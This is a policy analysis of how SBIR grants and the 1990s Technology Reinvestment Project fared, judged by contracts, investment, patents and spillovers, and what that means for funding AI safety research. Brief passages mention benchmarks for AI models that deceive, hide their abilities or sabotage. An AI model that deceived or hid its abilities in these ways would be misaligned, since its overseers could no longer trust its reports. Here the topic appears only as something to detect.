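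They then followed the firms until January 2023. The effects below are in percentage points.

| Outcome after the decision | Average for all firms | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | +11.4 | −8.6 |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | +11.8 | −0.6 |
| Any patent | 11.2% | +8.9 | −8.7 |
| Patent of above-median originality | 3.6% | +7.0 | −1.4 |
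| More than one further SBIR award | 3.1% | −0.7 | +9.3 |

A patent counts as original if it cites earlier patents from a wide range of fields. The open awards did well on the four outcomes the Air Force wanted. The conventional awards had no positive effect on any of them, but they did raise a firm's chance of winning more SBIR money. Defence officials call this repeat funding "lock-in" and consider it a failure, because they want SBIR to lead firms into larger contracts rather than support them indefinitely.

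In this sample, the estimated effect of conventional awards on contracts is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 7. The full set of proposals since 2003 narrows the range to between a loss of 4.5 points and a gain of 0.5, which is much stronger evidence that conventional awards do not increase contracts. Conventional awards also did not raise contracts, investment or patents between 2003 and 2016, when there were no open topics to draw away the best ideas.

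The sizes of the open awards' effects are less certain than their direction. In the full set of proposals, an open award raised the chance of a defence contract by about 7 percentage points rather than 11. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021, revised 2023), an earlier version of the study, put the effect on venture capital at 6 points, about half the later figure.

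Howell and colleagues think the $50,000 award helped firms mainly by letting them show that the military could use a product they were already developing for private customers. Firms could then take that evidence to investors and to other parts of the Defense Department, which awarded about half of the later contracts. Anduril, now a large maker of military technology, got its first government contract through an open topic in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in further contracts by 2023.

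### Whether different applicants explain the gap

About 10% of applicants to open topics already had venture capital, compared with 2% for conventional topics, and more of them came from San Francisco, Boston or New York. If such firms make better use of any award, the Air Force could have kept its narrow topics and recruited better applicants.

Adjusting for firms' age, size and technology hardly changed the gap between open and conventional awards. For defence contracts, it fell from 20 points to 18.6. When the researchers split the sample by age, the gap in venture capital came from the younger firms, but the gaps in contracts and original patents were larger and clearer among the older ones, so a surplus of start-ups can't explain the whole result.

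A stronger test used 507 firms that had applied to a conventional topic before applying to an open one. For these firms, winning an open award raised the chance of a later defence contract by 16 percentage points and of an original patent by 9. Conventional awards had almost no effect on them. Open awards also raised the chance of venture capital investment by 6 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for firm characteristics.

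The study also compared conventional topics with one another, using a computer model to measure how much the proposals for each topic varied. This assumes that looser topics attract more varied ideas. In the tightest two-thirds of topics, an award lowered the chance of a later patent by 3.4 percentage points. In the loosest third, it raised the chance by about 4 points, a difference of 7.4 points. Looser topics also seemed to help with defence contracts, but that difference was no longer significant after adjustment, and there was no clear difference for venture capital.

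The 2021 working paper adds a comparison with two other 2018 defence SBIR reforms, which attracted firms similar to the open applicants but kept specific topics and had smaller effects.

This kind of test cannot rule out every hidden difference between firms. Howell and colleagues estimated that, in the worst case, such differences could account for about half of the gap in contracts and venture capital, which would still leave a sizeable advantage for open topics. The evidence that openness helps is strongest for contracts and patents, while the venture capital result depends more on who applied.

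### Benefits to other firms

All these studies measure what happens to the firm that gets the money, so they miss any benefit to other firms that learn from its research. That benefit can even make the award seem less useful, because a firm that narrowly lost will look more successful if it copies the winner's idea.

Myers and Lanahan (2022) measured spillovers from SBIR awards. Some states automatically add their own money when a local firm wins an award, so similar firms in different states can receive different amounts. This let the researchers compare technologies that received more money with those that received less, counting patents by everyone working on them. *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs*, a later review by Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025), reports that other inventors produced about three more patents for every patent the funded firms produced.

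If that ratio is typical, a study that counts only the winner's patents misses about three quarters of the total. The ratio also supports one defence of commercial requirements, that firms working toward a product create knowledge other people can use. But the study that found it did not compare SBIR with grants that have no commercial requirement, so it can't show which kind produces more spillovers. It also leaves out unpatented work, which would include most results in alignment theory.

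### What the null result means for safety research

An agency would use a conventional topic to order safety research that has no commercial market, because it can specify the problem itself instead of waiting for a firm with a product to adapt. If conventional topics don't work, SBIR looks like a poor way to buy such research.

The conclusion depends on how success is measured. Howell and colleagues treat a later contract as proof that the military adopted a technology, because a prototype built under SBIR has no other way into regular military use. This makes sense for a new aircraft coating, but information can spread without a contract. If a firm discovers that a model misleads its operators, an officer can read the report and stop using the model, and an AI company can copy the firm's test for free.

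Suppose Halyard narrowly beats a rival for DARPA's contract to build a marketplace of AI agents. Halyard spends more than two years on the work and publishes the resulting benchmark, which several AI companies use to find and fix deceptive behaviour. The rival goes back to its chatbot filter, patents it, raises venture capital and sells it to the Air Force. A study of contracts, investment and patents would conclude that winning had harmed Halyard. It would measure the firm's revenue prospects correctly but leave out the reduction in deceptive behaviour, which was the reason for funding the work.

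The measures are therefore biased against work whose value its developers can't easily capture, because investors want a share of future revenue and a patent is useful mainly to someone who can charge for an invention or keep others from using it. Howell also had no data on whether anyone deployed the energy technologies, so even the successful Energy Department awards may have done more for the firms than for the energy system.

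The null result is more worrying for safety tools that the military intends to buy. If the Air Force orders a tool for testing targeting systems and nobody in the Defense Department later buys anything from the firm, the tool may well be unused. A later contract is an imperfect measure of use, because the researchers could link contracts to firms but not to particular inventions. Given the Air Force's experience, an agency that wants reliable testing software should still ask who will use it before writing the topic.

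Lock-in may also mean something different for safety research. If a firm with a product lives on one SBIR award after another, that is a sign that customers aren't interested. But a team working on a problem that no customer will pay to solve may have no other way to continue, so the repeated awards that defence officials count as failure could be what keeps its research going. They could also mean that the team has become good at writing applications. Myers and colleagues describe the same uncertainty about firms that win many awards, and cite evidence that at least some of them work on technologies that other winners don't pursue.

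The Air Force study also can't show what would happen if an agency dropped its commercial requirement, because evaluators scored commercialisation in both kinds of topic. Neither kind funded much basic research. Myers and colleagues argue that small firms are best at risky, inexpensive problems that the government can specify in advance, and that universities and philanthropies are better suited to problems it can't specify. Much alignment theory belongs in the second group, so a poor record for narrow engineering topics is little evidence of how a theorist would use a grant.

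The study suggests that an agency should specify the problem and leave the method open. The Energy Department set its own topics, but they often covered a whole area, such as solar hardware and software. Howell and colleagues think this breadth may help explain why the department's awards worked better than the Air Force's conventional ones. An agency funding safety research could likewise ask for ways to detect a model that hides its abilities and let applicants choose the test, whereas DARPA's influence topic specifies the test in detail.

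Fully open topics are less promising for non-commercial work. They succeeded partly because firms brought technology they were already developing for private markets, and a firm studying catastrophic risk rarely has such technology. In 2022 Congress required every part of the Defense Department with an SBIR programme to run at least one open topic a year, and the Air Force has aimed to put 80% of its SBIR budget into them. This shift should help companies that sell AI security or evaluation tools, but it may leave less money for safety problems that an agency cares about and no firm would choose to work on.

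### Better outcome data

A fair test of safety awards would still compare narrow winners with narrow losers, but on different outcomes. Independent experts who didn't know which firms had won could assess what each firm had produced on the topic after three or five years. Other teams could try to reproduce the results. Evaluators could ask AI companies and government testers which methods they used, including free ones, and whether any finding had led them to change or delay a system. Evaluators could also check whether the researchers were still working on the problem, which would measure discontinuation directly.

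Even these data would describe only firms, and Myers and colleagues argue that it matters more whether an idea would have appeared without the programme. If a rival would have published the same test a month later, Halyard's award added little, even if many companies used the test. An evaluator could compare how quickly the whole field made progress on safety problems that an agency narrowly decided to fund and on those it narrowly rejected. This would require agencies to keep records of the topics they rejected.

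They would also need many more safety topics than they have now. The average conventional topic in the Air Force study had about 14 applicants, so ten safety topics would attract roughly 140, about a ninth of the conventional sample. The margin of error on an outcome like defence contracts would then be about three times as wide, or nearly 50 percentage points either way. A study that size would probably fail to detect even a 30-point increase in a firm's chance of producing a useful safety method.

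## What SBIR records show about awards, sales and AI safety firms

The natural experiments measured how an award affected firms that applied to a few agencies. Government records cover every winner and show who paid each firm after its award. They give a sense of how firms operate under the programme's commercial requirement, but they can't show how a winner would have done without SBIR.

The fullest recent study of these records is the National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026), written by a committee of outside experts. In fiscal year 2023 the department spent nearly $2.9 billion on the two programmes. That was about 2% of its spending on research, development and testing, but about 11% of its budget for early-stage research, where most AI safety work would fall.

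### Who pays after a defence award

The committee identified 5,919 firms that won at least one defence SBIR or STTR award between 2012 and 2020, then looked for other federal funding they had received. It counted only sums of at least $1.5 million, which was more than a Phase II award paid at the time and about the median for known Phase III awards. It found that 63% of the firms had received such funding, more than half of them from the Defense Department.

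Most of the defence money paid for more research. Of the firms that received it, 85% had research contracts, while only 15% won procurement contracts, which buy finished goods and services. This is fairly good news for a company like Halyard. The usual customer after SBIR is another government research office, so a safety firm might keep going for years without selling a product, though it would still need an official who wanted its particular research.

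Between 2012 and 2020 the department spent $13.5 billion on SBIR and STTR awards, and the winning firms received $59.2 billion in other defence contracts, more than $4 for every dollar of awards. The National Academies take this as a sign that defence officials value the firms, but warn against reading it as a return on investment, because the $59.2 billion is also public spending. Nobody has calculated the same ratio for the department's other research programmes, so it is hard to say whether this one is high.

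The ratio also includes everything a firm sells to the department, whether or not the work grew out of SBIR. Suppose Halyard finishes its $1.8 million Phase II project, drops its research on deception and wins an $8 million contract to maintain an Air Force payroll system. Its ratio would be 4.4, almost exactly the average, even though it had stopped doing safety research.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, used a narrower measure in *Small Business Research Programs* (2024). It counted the sales and investments that firms attributed to their awards. Firms with 16 to 49 Phase II awards reported $1.15 for each Phase II dollar, of which at most $0.66 came from the Defense Department or from Phase III awards. The two studies cover different firms, and GAO relied on what companies reported, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still,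 the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the $4 paid for work with no direct link to SBIR.

The committee also compared the winners with more than 34,000 firms that did federal research without a defence SBIR award. Winners were about 20 percentage points more likely to get a defence contract outside the programme, and 28 points more likely to get one for research. But they were also younger, patented more and attracted more private finance. The committee adjusted for differences between firms but still describes the result as a correlation. Since the Air Force's conventional awards did not raise the chances of a contract for firms that narrowly won them, part of the gap is probably because the firms that win awards were already more likely to get contracts.

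Firms with only one or two Phase I awards did modestly better than the comparison group, while firms with five or more did much better. The National Academies think that repeated projects teach a firm how defence contracting works and introduce it to the people who control other budgets. The pattern could also arise because weak firms drop out before their fifth award. Most firms never win five, and 55% of those that won a defence Phase I award between fiscal years 2012 and 2023 won exactly one.

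### Why Phase III is poorly recorded

The committee used this indirect method because the department has no systematic record of Phase III. The Small Business Administration tracks Phase I and II awards, but Phase III money comes from ordinary budgets, and each military service defines and codes Phase III differently. Sometimes the only record that a contract is Phase III is a phrase in its description or an internal note.

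Phase III is also hard to track because its rules are flexible. Any federal agency can make a Phase III award, at any time and for any amount. A subcontract from a large defence company can also count, but public data on subcontracts are incomplete. A bigger company may license the technology or buy the firm, and the sales then appear under another name. According to the National Academies, nearly 20% of acquisitions of these firms are by a leading defence contractor. Cohen (2026), which compares the agencies' programmes, lists documenting the move to Phase III among the Defense Department's main difficulties.

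Firms' own reports don't fill the gap. Firms must tell the Small Business Administration (SBA) at certain points what their past awards have earned, but GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (September 2026) found that they had supplied the required data for less than half of their earlier awards. Some agencies had never told applicants about the requirement. SBA officials said they wouldn't rely on even a complete set of reports unless it was checked against a source such as tax records.

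Technology readiness levels also measure progress, on a scale from 1 for an idea to 9 for something that has worked in use. The department doesn't record these levels consistently for SBIR projects either. The National Academies cite an estimate that moving a component from level 3 to level 6 takes five years and costs about $20 million, roughly eleven times a typical DARPA Phase II award. A promising project therefore usually needs another sponsor long before it has anything to sell.

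The sponsor may have lost interest by then. Defense officials told GAO that the department often declines to buy the results of successful SBIR projects because its needs, managers or budgets have changed since the award. The technology then arrives too early or too late, and the work can be discontinued regardless of its quality. AI safety projects seem especially vulnerable to this. By the time Halyard delivers its marketplace, AI companies may have replaced all ten of the language models it was built on.

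SBIR's data rules may also discourage firms from sharing what they learn. For 20 years, the government cannot release a firm's SBIR data outside government for commercial, manufacturing or procurement purposes without written permission. Anything the firm discloses in a patent loses this protection, so some firms prefer not to patent. The protection helps a company sell a testing tool but also gives it a reason to keep the method secret, even though the public would gain most if every AI developer could use it.

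### Firms that win again and again

A few companies win so often that critics call them "SBIR mills". GAO found that 22 firms each received 50 or more Phase II awards between fiscal years 2011 and 2020. They made up 0.3% of the 6,865 firms with any Phase II award but received 11% of the awards and 10% of the money. The most successful firm won 235 Phase II awards, and $331 million in all. The 22 firms had a median size of 161 employees, compared with six for firms with 15 awards or fewer.

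The complaint is that such firms live on awards, sell little and crowd out newcomers. GAO's figures partly support it:

| Phase II awards, 2011–2020 | Firms | Private sales and investment per Phase II dollar | Defence sales and investment per Phase II dollar | Awards leading to a patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 6,717 | not measured | not measured | 4.2% |
| 16–49 | 126 | $0.32 | $0.40 | 5.1% |
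| 50 or more | 22 | $0.19 | $0.45 | 3.4% |

The most frequent winners earned less from private customers and slightly more from the military. Ten of the 22 mainly develop military technology, which may have no other buyer. Officials at six agencies told GAO that repeat winners had helped meet their research needs. NASA officials, for example, said that few firms know much about heliophysics, the study of the sun's effects on space. The officials cited no measurements to support their view.

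The National Academies reach a much more favourable conclusion. In their data, firms with more than 50 Phase I awards were more likely than comparable firms outside the programme to obtain patents, private investment and defence procurement contracts. For most of the 2010s, these firms turned about 60% of their Phase I awards into Phase II awards, compared with 45% to 50% for other winners. At least one part of the department hides firms' names and award histories from reviewers, so reviewers' familiarity with a firm can't explain every award.

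Both sets of findings can be true, because GAO counted awards and the National Academies counted firms. The 22 firms averaged 103 Phase II awards. If each award had an independent 3.4% chance of leading to a patent, a firm with 103 awards would have a 97% chance of at least one patent. A firm with two awards and a 4.2% chance on each would have only an 8% chance. Counting firms therefore makes the frequent winner look far more inventive, even though each of its awards is less likely to lead to a patent. GAO's measure is more useful to an official deciding where the next award should go.

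The evidence doesn't show that repeat winners abuse the programme. The difference in patents is small, and a company that works for the military can be expected to have low private sales. But the claim that repeat winners supply research the government needs is based largely on what officials say and later contracts. None of these figures measures the quality of the research, which would matter most for a team that had spent ten years on a safety problem with no market.

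### The sales tests

Congress has responded to the complaint by requiring frequent winners to show progress. The Small Business Administration's (SBA) *Performance Benchmark Requirements* (2023) sets out two tests. One measures transition, meaning only the move from Phase I to Phase II, and the other measures sales. A 2022 law added stricter versions for the most frequent winners, and in September 2026 the SBA proposed replacing the original sales test.

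| Test | Firms covered | Requirement | Penalty for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition, 2013 | 21 or more Phase I awards in 5 years | One Phase II award for every four Phase I | No new Phase I proposals |
| Sales, 2013 | 16 or more Phase II awards in 10 years | $100,000 in sales or investment per Phase II award, or patents equal to 15% of those awards | No new Phase I proposals |
| Transition, 2022 | 51 or more Phase I awards in 5 years | One Phase II award for every two Phase I | At most 20 new awards per agency |
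| Sales, 2022 | 51 or more Phase II awards in 10 years | $250,000 per Phase II award, or $450,000 for firms with 101 or more | At most 20 new awards per agency |
| Sales, proposed in 2026 | More than 25 Phase II awards in 5 years | 33% of revenue from outside Phases I and II, rising to 50% in fiscal 2028 | No new Phase I proposals |

The tests have had little effect so far. An earlier GAO audit, reported by HSToday, found that the government had applied the original sales test only once, in 2014, when 12 firms failed. In 2023, six firms failed the stricter 2022 tests, and GAO thought only two of them might lose awards as a result. GAO also calculated that if the stricter transition test had applied in earlier years, firms would have lost about 165 awards worth $27.5 million, or 0.6% of all Phase I money in that period.

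People disagree about whether sales to the government count towards the 2022 test. The National Academies believe they don't, and object that a firm could fail for supplying the military, as the programme asked it to. SBA's page excludes federally funded payments from "covered sales", but the term appears in a rule about which sales a firm must document. The rule could also mean that a firm must document its private sales but may still count its federal ones. GAO seems to have read it this way, because it suggested that firms could meet the test by choosing topics likely to lead to federal contracts.

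The 2026 proposal avoids the problem because it counts Phase III awards and all other government contracts as outside revenue. In the Small Business Administration's example, a firm has revenue of $4 million over three years, including $1.2 million from outside Phases I and II. The firm fails because that share is only 30%. Coughter, writing for SSTI, a non-profit that works on regional innovation policy, found only 27 firms with enough recent awards to face the new test. GAO counted 148 firms with enough Phase II awards between 2011 and 2020 to face the old one. The new test is stricter but covers far fewer companies. It was due to take effect on November 15, 2026.

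Halyard would need 26 Phase II awards in five years before the new test applied to it, which is hardly possible for six people. The tests could still affect safety research through larger firms. Companies with more than 50 recent awards had an average of 44 different lead researchers on their defence projects, according to the National Academies. One programme manager told its committee that these companies handle proposals and contracts for researchers who might otherwise never get into SBIR. A safety researcher who didn't want to start a company could join one of them.

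The transition test makes that route less promising. When GAO asked ten firms how they might respond to the stricter version, five said they could turn to lower-risk ideas more likely to reach Phase II. Two others said they might move to agencies that make more Phase II awards. The National Academies have a similar worry, because researchers often need several Phase I awards to get an idea right, and each false start lowers the firm's score. An interpretability project with a one in five chance of working would probably lower that score too, even if success would be very valuable.

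The National Academies want Congress to drop strict limits based on past awards and to count federal funding as commercialisation. SBTC, a trade group for small technology firms, publicised these recommendations while Congress was negotiating the programme's renewal. The April 2026 law instead added the cap on each firm's proposals.

### Who chooses the question

Open topics should give safety researchers more room to choose their own problems. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) found that open topics accounted for 3,027 of the 6,307 SBIR and STTR awards in fiscal year 2023 (48%), and for $2.2 billion of the $4.5 billion awarded. Their share had averaged about 40% over the previous four years. Most of the recent growth came from the Defense Department, after Congress required its components to offer open topics.

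The share of awards that came from open topics varied widely by agency. All awards from NSF and the Agriculture, Commerce and Education departments came from open topics, compared with 41% at the Defense Department and none at the Homeland Security and Transportation departments, NASA or the Environmental Protection Agency. Agencies that buy technology for their own use mostly specify the topics themselves, so firms have the most freedom to choose what they work on at the agencies least likely to become their customers.

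The labels "open" and "conventional" are also unreliable, because the government has never defined an open topic. GAO's analysts removed the agencies' names from nearly 1,000 topics and scored how specific each one was. At three agencies, more than a third of the solicitations labelled conventional were as broad as those that other agencies called open. A safety researcher who searched only for topics labelled open would miss some broad solicitations.

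The growth may not last at the smaller defence agencies. Open topics bring in new firms, but they attract so many varied proposals that small offices struggle to review them. The National Academies recommend that Congress allow open topics but not require them.

### Finding AI safety in the records

GAO and the National Academies sort SBIR awards by agency, phase, type of topic and type of firm. None of these categories separates AI safety from other work, so their totals can't show how much SBIR money AI safety has received. A count would have to start with the individual awards in the government's public database, which includes a short abstract of each project.

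The obvious search terms are robustness, explainability, AI assurance, red-teaming, verification and alignment. Most of them would return a lot of unrelated engineering, because almost any hardware can be "robust", chip designers do "verification", and "alignment" is a routine problem with lasers and antennas. They would also miss some real safety work, such as DARPA's topic on deceptive agents, which was called "Influence Benchmarks for AI Systems". Somebody would have to read the abstracts, preferably two people working separately, which is how GAO classified repeat winners by their websites.

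Following the firms afterwards would take more work. GAO found that many award records had no company identifier, that some firms had several, and that some identifiers belonged to more than one firm. It had to use commercial databases built for fraud investigators to identify the firms. The National Academies linked Phase I projects to later Phase II projects by comparing the text of their abstracts, which would also work for safety projects. Tracking projects beyond Phase II would be harder because of the missing Phase III records.

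Even a complete list of safety awards might be too short to show whether safety projects do worse than others. By fiscal year 2020, fewer than 30% of defence Phase I awards to less experienced firms were leading to Phase II. At a rate of 30%, five safety awards would have a 17% chance of producing no Phase II award, and ten would have about a 3% chance.

Solicitations such as DARPA's influence topic give some idea of what agencies want. GAO illustrates open topics with a proposal to create realistic synthetic mammograms of under-represented groups to reduce bias in AI that detects breast cancer, but it doesn't say whether the proposal won an award. Both projects would test or correct a kind of system that people already use or want to sell, and the commercial requirement should cause the least trouble for work like this. Two examples can't establish a pattern, though, and they don't show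 how many alignment theorists have applied.

If alignment theory turned out to be missing from the database, reviewers might have rejected it, nobody might have proposed it, or, with conventional topics, no agency might have asked for it. A firm can't propose a theory of deceptive training under a topic that calls for a conductive coating. Conventional topics accounted for $2.3 billion of awards in fiscal year 2023, so for about half the money, agencies choose the research problems before any reviewer sees a proposal.

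For the other half, a lack of applicants seems more likely than a high rate of rejection. Many theorists work at universities and non-profits, so they aren't eligible to lead a project, and the commercial score would probably put off many of the rest. The public database can't confirm this, because it lists only winners. NSF's files might, but only if they include the initial pitches, because a theorist turned away at that stage wouldn't appear among the rejected proposals.

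## The Technology Reinvestment Project and defence conversion in the 1990s

The Technology Reinvestment Project, which the Defense Department ran from 1993 to 1996, required companies to pay at least half the cost of their projects and show that the technology could support itself commercially within five years. SBIR applicants also have to describe a future market, but they don't have to bring outside money at the start.

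The project grew out of the military cutbacks at the end of the Cold War. *The Technology Reinvestment Project*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office (Schmidt 1993), gives an estimate that the cuts would eliminate 1.4 million defence-related jobs between 1992 and 1998. In 1992 Congress passed a law to support defence conversion, the move of workers, towns and companies from military to civilian production. That law led to the project, which President Clinton called "Operation Restore Jobs".

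DARPA managed the Technology Reinvestment Project and wanted the armed forces to get cheaper and more advanced equipment from companies that also had civilian customers. The officials who ran the project never saw it as a jobs programme, according to Jay Stowsky's *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1997). The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Dual Use Research Project Report* (1996) gives a Gulf War example of the advantages of buying commercial equipment. A satellite navigation receiver built to military specifications would have cost $34,000 and taken about 18 months to deliver. The forces instead bought commercial receivers, which cost $1,300 each and were available immediately.

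Two earlier Pentagon programmes had also tried to develop technology for both military and commercial markets. One developed very fast integrated circuits, and the other, the Strategic Computing Program, paid for much of DARPA's AI research in the 1980s. According to Stowsky, both drifted towards products that only the military wanted, and some manufacturers built separate production lines for these products. DARPA hoped that a commercial requirement would keep the new project closer to the commercial market.

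### How a proposal qualified

Companies had to apply in industry-led teams. A typical team combined defence and commercial firms, often with a university or a government laboratory. Reviewers judged proposals on technical and economic grounds, and winners received money for a fixed period, with technical milestones agreed in advance. Awards ranged from $130,000 to $80 million and averaged about $5.8 million. For each federal dollar, the partners contributed an average of $1.33 from non-federal sources, or about $7.7 million for an average award.

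One team proposed a turbo alternator, a small turbine that generates electricity for a hybrid vehicle. To qualify, the alternator needed a military use. It could go in tanks, where a hybrid engine gives off less heat and is harder for infrared sensors to detect. It also needed civilian customers who could sustain the technology within five years, and the obvious candidates were city bus operators, who could use a small, efficient engine with low emissions. The partners had to pay at least half the cost, which gave them a reason to drop the design if it wasn't working. Stowsky uses the alternator as an example of a project whose military and commercial requirements matched, but doesn't report whether military or civilian customers bought it.

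Most of the other projects also had customers who were easy to picture. *Technology Reinvestment Project* (Cooper, 1995), GAO's testimony to the Senate, describes 11 projects that auditors chose at random. Six appear below, with their total cost to government and industry.

| Project | Total cost | Military benefit | Expected civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncooled infrared sensors | $11.5m | Night driving, rifle scopes | Firefighting, traffic monitoring |
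| Wearable computers | $11.1m | Aircraft maintenance | Factory work, policing |
| Ship repair centre | $2.4m | Stronger ship repair industry | Shipyards, power plants |
| Vehicle rescue tools | $1.6m | Work for explosives experts | Fire departments |
| Mobile generators | $1.5m | Power for tanks and remote bases | Hospitals, remote homes |
| Surgical simulator | $1.2m | Training on battlefield wounds | Knee surgery |

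The infrared sensors show how a commercial requirement could help the military. The army's existing sensors needed cooling units and cost $30,000 to $40,000 each, too much to issue them to ordinary soldiers. The military bought about 10,000 a year, but the Potomac Institute estimated the potential civilian market for a cheaper, uncooled version at about 100,000. The military could not get a low price without civilian sales, but if firefighters and factories bought enough of the uncooled sensors, the price might fall to between $1,000 and $10,000, and the army could equip far more troops.

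The rules were less strict than they appeared. Schmidt warned that some teams could count money from other federal agencies towards their half of the cost. If a team's $5 million share of a $10 million project included $2 million from another agency, taxpayers would cover 70% of the bill. The average of $1.33 in non-federal money suggests that this did not happen often. The five-year test may also have been weaker in practice. One of Cooper's 11 projects was a new kind of gear for helicopters, which officials did not expect anyone to use until the Army bought a new version of the Apache in about 2010.

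### Results and forecasts

The Potomac Institute, a non-profit, carried out the main evaluation, which SSTI's *TRP Review Finds Benefits* summarises. The institute reviewed 112 of the 133 technology development projects and found that 33% of them had successfully moved into military use, compared with an estimated 18% for ordinary defence research and procurement. It also found that 33% had already reached the commercial market, and expected another 61% to do so soon.

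Only the two 33% figures describe results that had already occurred. About 37 projects had reached the market, and the reviewers expected about 68 more to follow, leaving about seven that would not. The implied success rate of 94% would be extraordinary for new technology, and many of the projects were still running when the review came out. The reviewers also relied on information from company staff and DARPA's own project managers, who both had reason to be hopeful.

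The military result is firmer, because the rate would still be 28% even if none of the 21 projects outside the review had reached the military. The 18% used for comparison is more doubtful, because it is an estimate for research chosen in a different way. Companies that have to pay half the cost will tend to propose technology that already works fairly well, while ordinary programmes can include more risky projects. The commercial requirement could therefore have raised the transition rate by selecting easier projects rather than by making projects more successful.

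DARPA and another Pentagon research office also paid for the study, according to the Potomac Institute's preface. The institute had an earlier DARPA grant for its 1996 report on the project, and a former DARPA office director coordinated the panel behind that report. These ties don't make the figures wrong, but an agency's contractor is not the ideal judge of whether the agency's programme worked. The 1996 panel acknowledged that it had to "substitute extrapolation for hard data" because few products were finished at the time.

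The National Commission for Economic Conversion and Disarmament, a Washington group, reached a much less favourable verdict. It found that a substantial majority of the Pentagon's dual-use projects leaned strongly towards military production, according to *Key Problems*, a Foreign Policy In Focus article by Greg Bischak, an economist and member of the commission. Bischak estimates that only 20% of the $1.4 billion spent on the Technology Reinvestment Project and its successor between 1993 and 1997 served conversion. He was an advocate too, and argued in the same article for moving more of the defence budget to civilian needs.

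The two evaluations contradict each other less than they seem to. If an infrared sensor went into a rifle scope, the Potomac Institute would count it as a success, and the commission would count it as another military product. Cooper's sample is small, but GAO had less stake in the answer than either group, and its auditors visited companies and interviewed military experts. They judged that six of the 11 projects clearly aimed at military needs and that the other five helped the military indirectly, for example by keeping a supplier in business. None of these figures measures what the public gained from the civilian products, such as cleaner air from hybrid buses.

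### The "but for" dilemma

Critics kept asking whether companies would have done the research without the government's money, and Stowsky explains why DARPA had no good answer. Officials could point to a feature that only the military wanted, which industry would never have developed alone, but choosing projects for such features would repeat the mistake of the 1980s. If they pointed to a large civilian market instead, critics could say that companies would have pursued it anyway.

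The turbo alternator had both problems. The best evidence that the grant had made a difference was that the engine was hard for infrared sensors to detect, but this feature had no value to civilian customers such as bus operators. There was a civilian market for a clean and efficient engine, so a manufacturer might have built one without the grant.

A commercial requirement makes the dilemma sharper, because a team must show that customers will pay and also, to answer the "but for" question, that they won't pay enough to support the project without public funding. Only projects with a real but insufficient market honestly meet both conditions. In AI safety, a new evaluation service with a few early customers might be one.

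Recipients gave mixed accounts of how much the grants mattered. Many freely told Stowsky or others that the grant had only accelerated an investment they were already planning. In the Potomac Institute's questionnaires and case studies, most teams said they would not have started their projects without the government, or at least not on the same scale. Both can be true, since a company might have gone ahead later and with less money. Companies that hope for more grants also have a reason to say that grants matter.

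The Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program shared the cost of industrial research, as the Technology Reinvestment Project did, but had no military purpose. NIST, the department's standards institute, ran the programme and asked applicants for a research plan, a business plan and an explanation of how the country would benefit. The programme paid for research but not product development. Its budget rose from $68 million in fiscal year 1993 to $431 million in 1995, so Congress wanted to know what it had achieved.

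GAO's *Performance Measurement* (1995) examined six results that NIST had reported and found four of them overstated or poorly supported. For example, NIST wrote that the programme had more than quadrupled American research on advanced printed wiring boards, which connect the parts of electronic devices. The evidence came from one joint venture of five companies. The companies had 29 research projects under way and estimated that they would have started only 6.5 of them without the award.

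But the wiring board industry had about 800 manufacturers and spent at least $26.5 million on research in 1992, while the joint venture spent about $5.7 million a year. If its 29 projects each cost about the same, the award added roughly $4.4 million a year, which would raise the industry's research spending by a fifth at most. NIST objected that the industry total included research that wasn't "advanced", but GAO replied that the joint venture's spending did too.

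In a survey of 26 early recipients, four said they would definitely have pursued the technology without the award, and ten said they probably would have. NIST did not mention this, and emphasised instead that 15 of the 28 answers about the award's most important effect concerned the ability to do risky, long-term research. All 14 recipients who would definitely or probably have gone ahead said they would have worked at a different level of effort. This suggests that about half of the projects would have happened in some form, so the awards added something to most projects, but less than the awards' full value.

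NIST also wanted to use technical milestones as a sign of long-term economic success. GAO noted that one project had met all of its milestones before the lead company went bankrupt, which is a good reason to doubt that milestones predict sales. For safety research, the case also shows that a commercial failure may reveal little about the quality of the science. NIST later reviewed its first group of completed projects and made another forecast, suggesting that billions of dollars were "likely to flow into the U.S. economy".

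Stowsky thinks supporters would have done better to argue that grants bring technology sooner, so that American companies could establish themselves in a market before foreign competitors. Stowsky also gives a counterargument: a country may gain more by letting others pay for the early mistakes and then copying the results. In that case, the government should spend more on helping firms adopt technology and less on inventing it.

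Getting results sooner is a stronger reason to fund AI safety research than it was to fund bus engines. Suppose an AI company would develop a test for hidden sabotage by 2030, and a grant to an outside team would produce the same test in 2028. The test would have existed eventually without the grant, but the grant would allow every model released in those two years to be tested. How much that is worth depends on whether a dangerous model appears in the meantime and whether its developer would act on the result. A yes-or-no answer to the "but for" question leaves out this benefit.

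### The pull towards the military

At first, the armed services had little control over the project. A council of civilian agencies, including NSF, NASA and the Energy Department, ran the competitions with DARPA, and the services had no seats on it. In September 1994 Congress made the services' research chiefs full members and gave them a part in choosing topics and judging proposals. Republicans won control of Congress that November, and by April 1995 the services had to hold a majority on each selection panel and the Pentagon had to explain to Congress which military need each new project would meet.

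DARPA responded by cutting the number of technology areas from 13 to eight and assigning a military official to help manage projects in six of them. It also stopped accepting proposals for spreading existing technology among firms and for teaching manufacturing, because both seemed less relevant to defence. These two kinds of proposal received $293 million over the project's life, about a quarter of the total.

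Stowsky saw the danger most clearly in flat-panel displays. The project funded some of these as part of a wider Pentagon effort to build an American display industry. The displays had to work in deserts and the Arctic, remain readable in bright sunlight and night combat, and come in unusual sizes. Few civilian customers wanted any of this. If they kept buying foreign screens, the Pentagon would have paid for another separate military industry. *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues* (White, Bell and colleagues, 1996) points out more generally that a dual-use product can still find no civilian market because of its cost, its performance or the regulations that apply to it.

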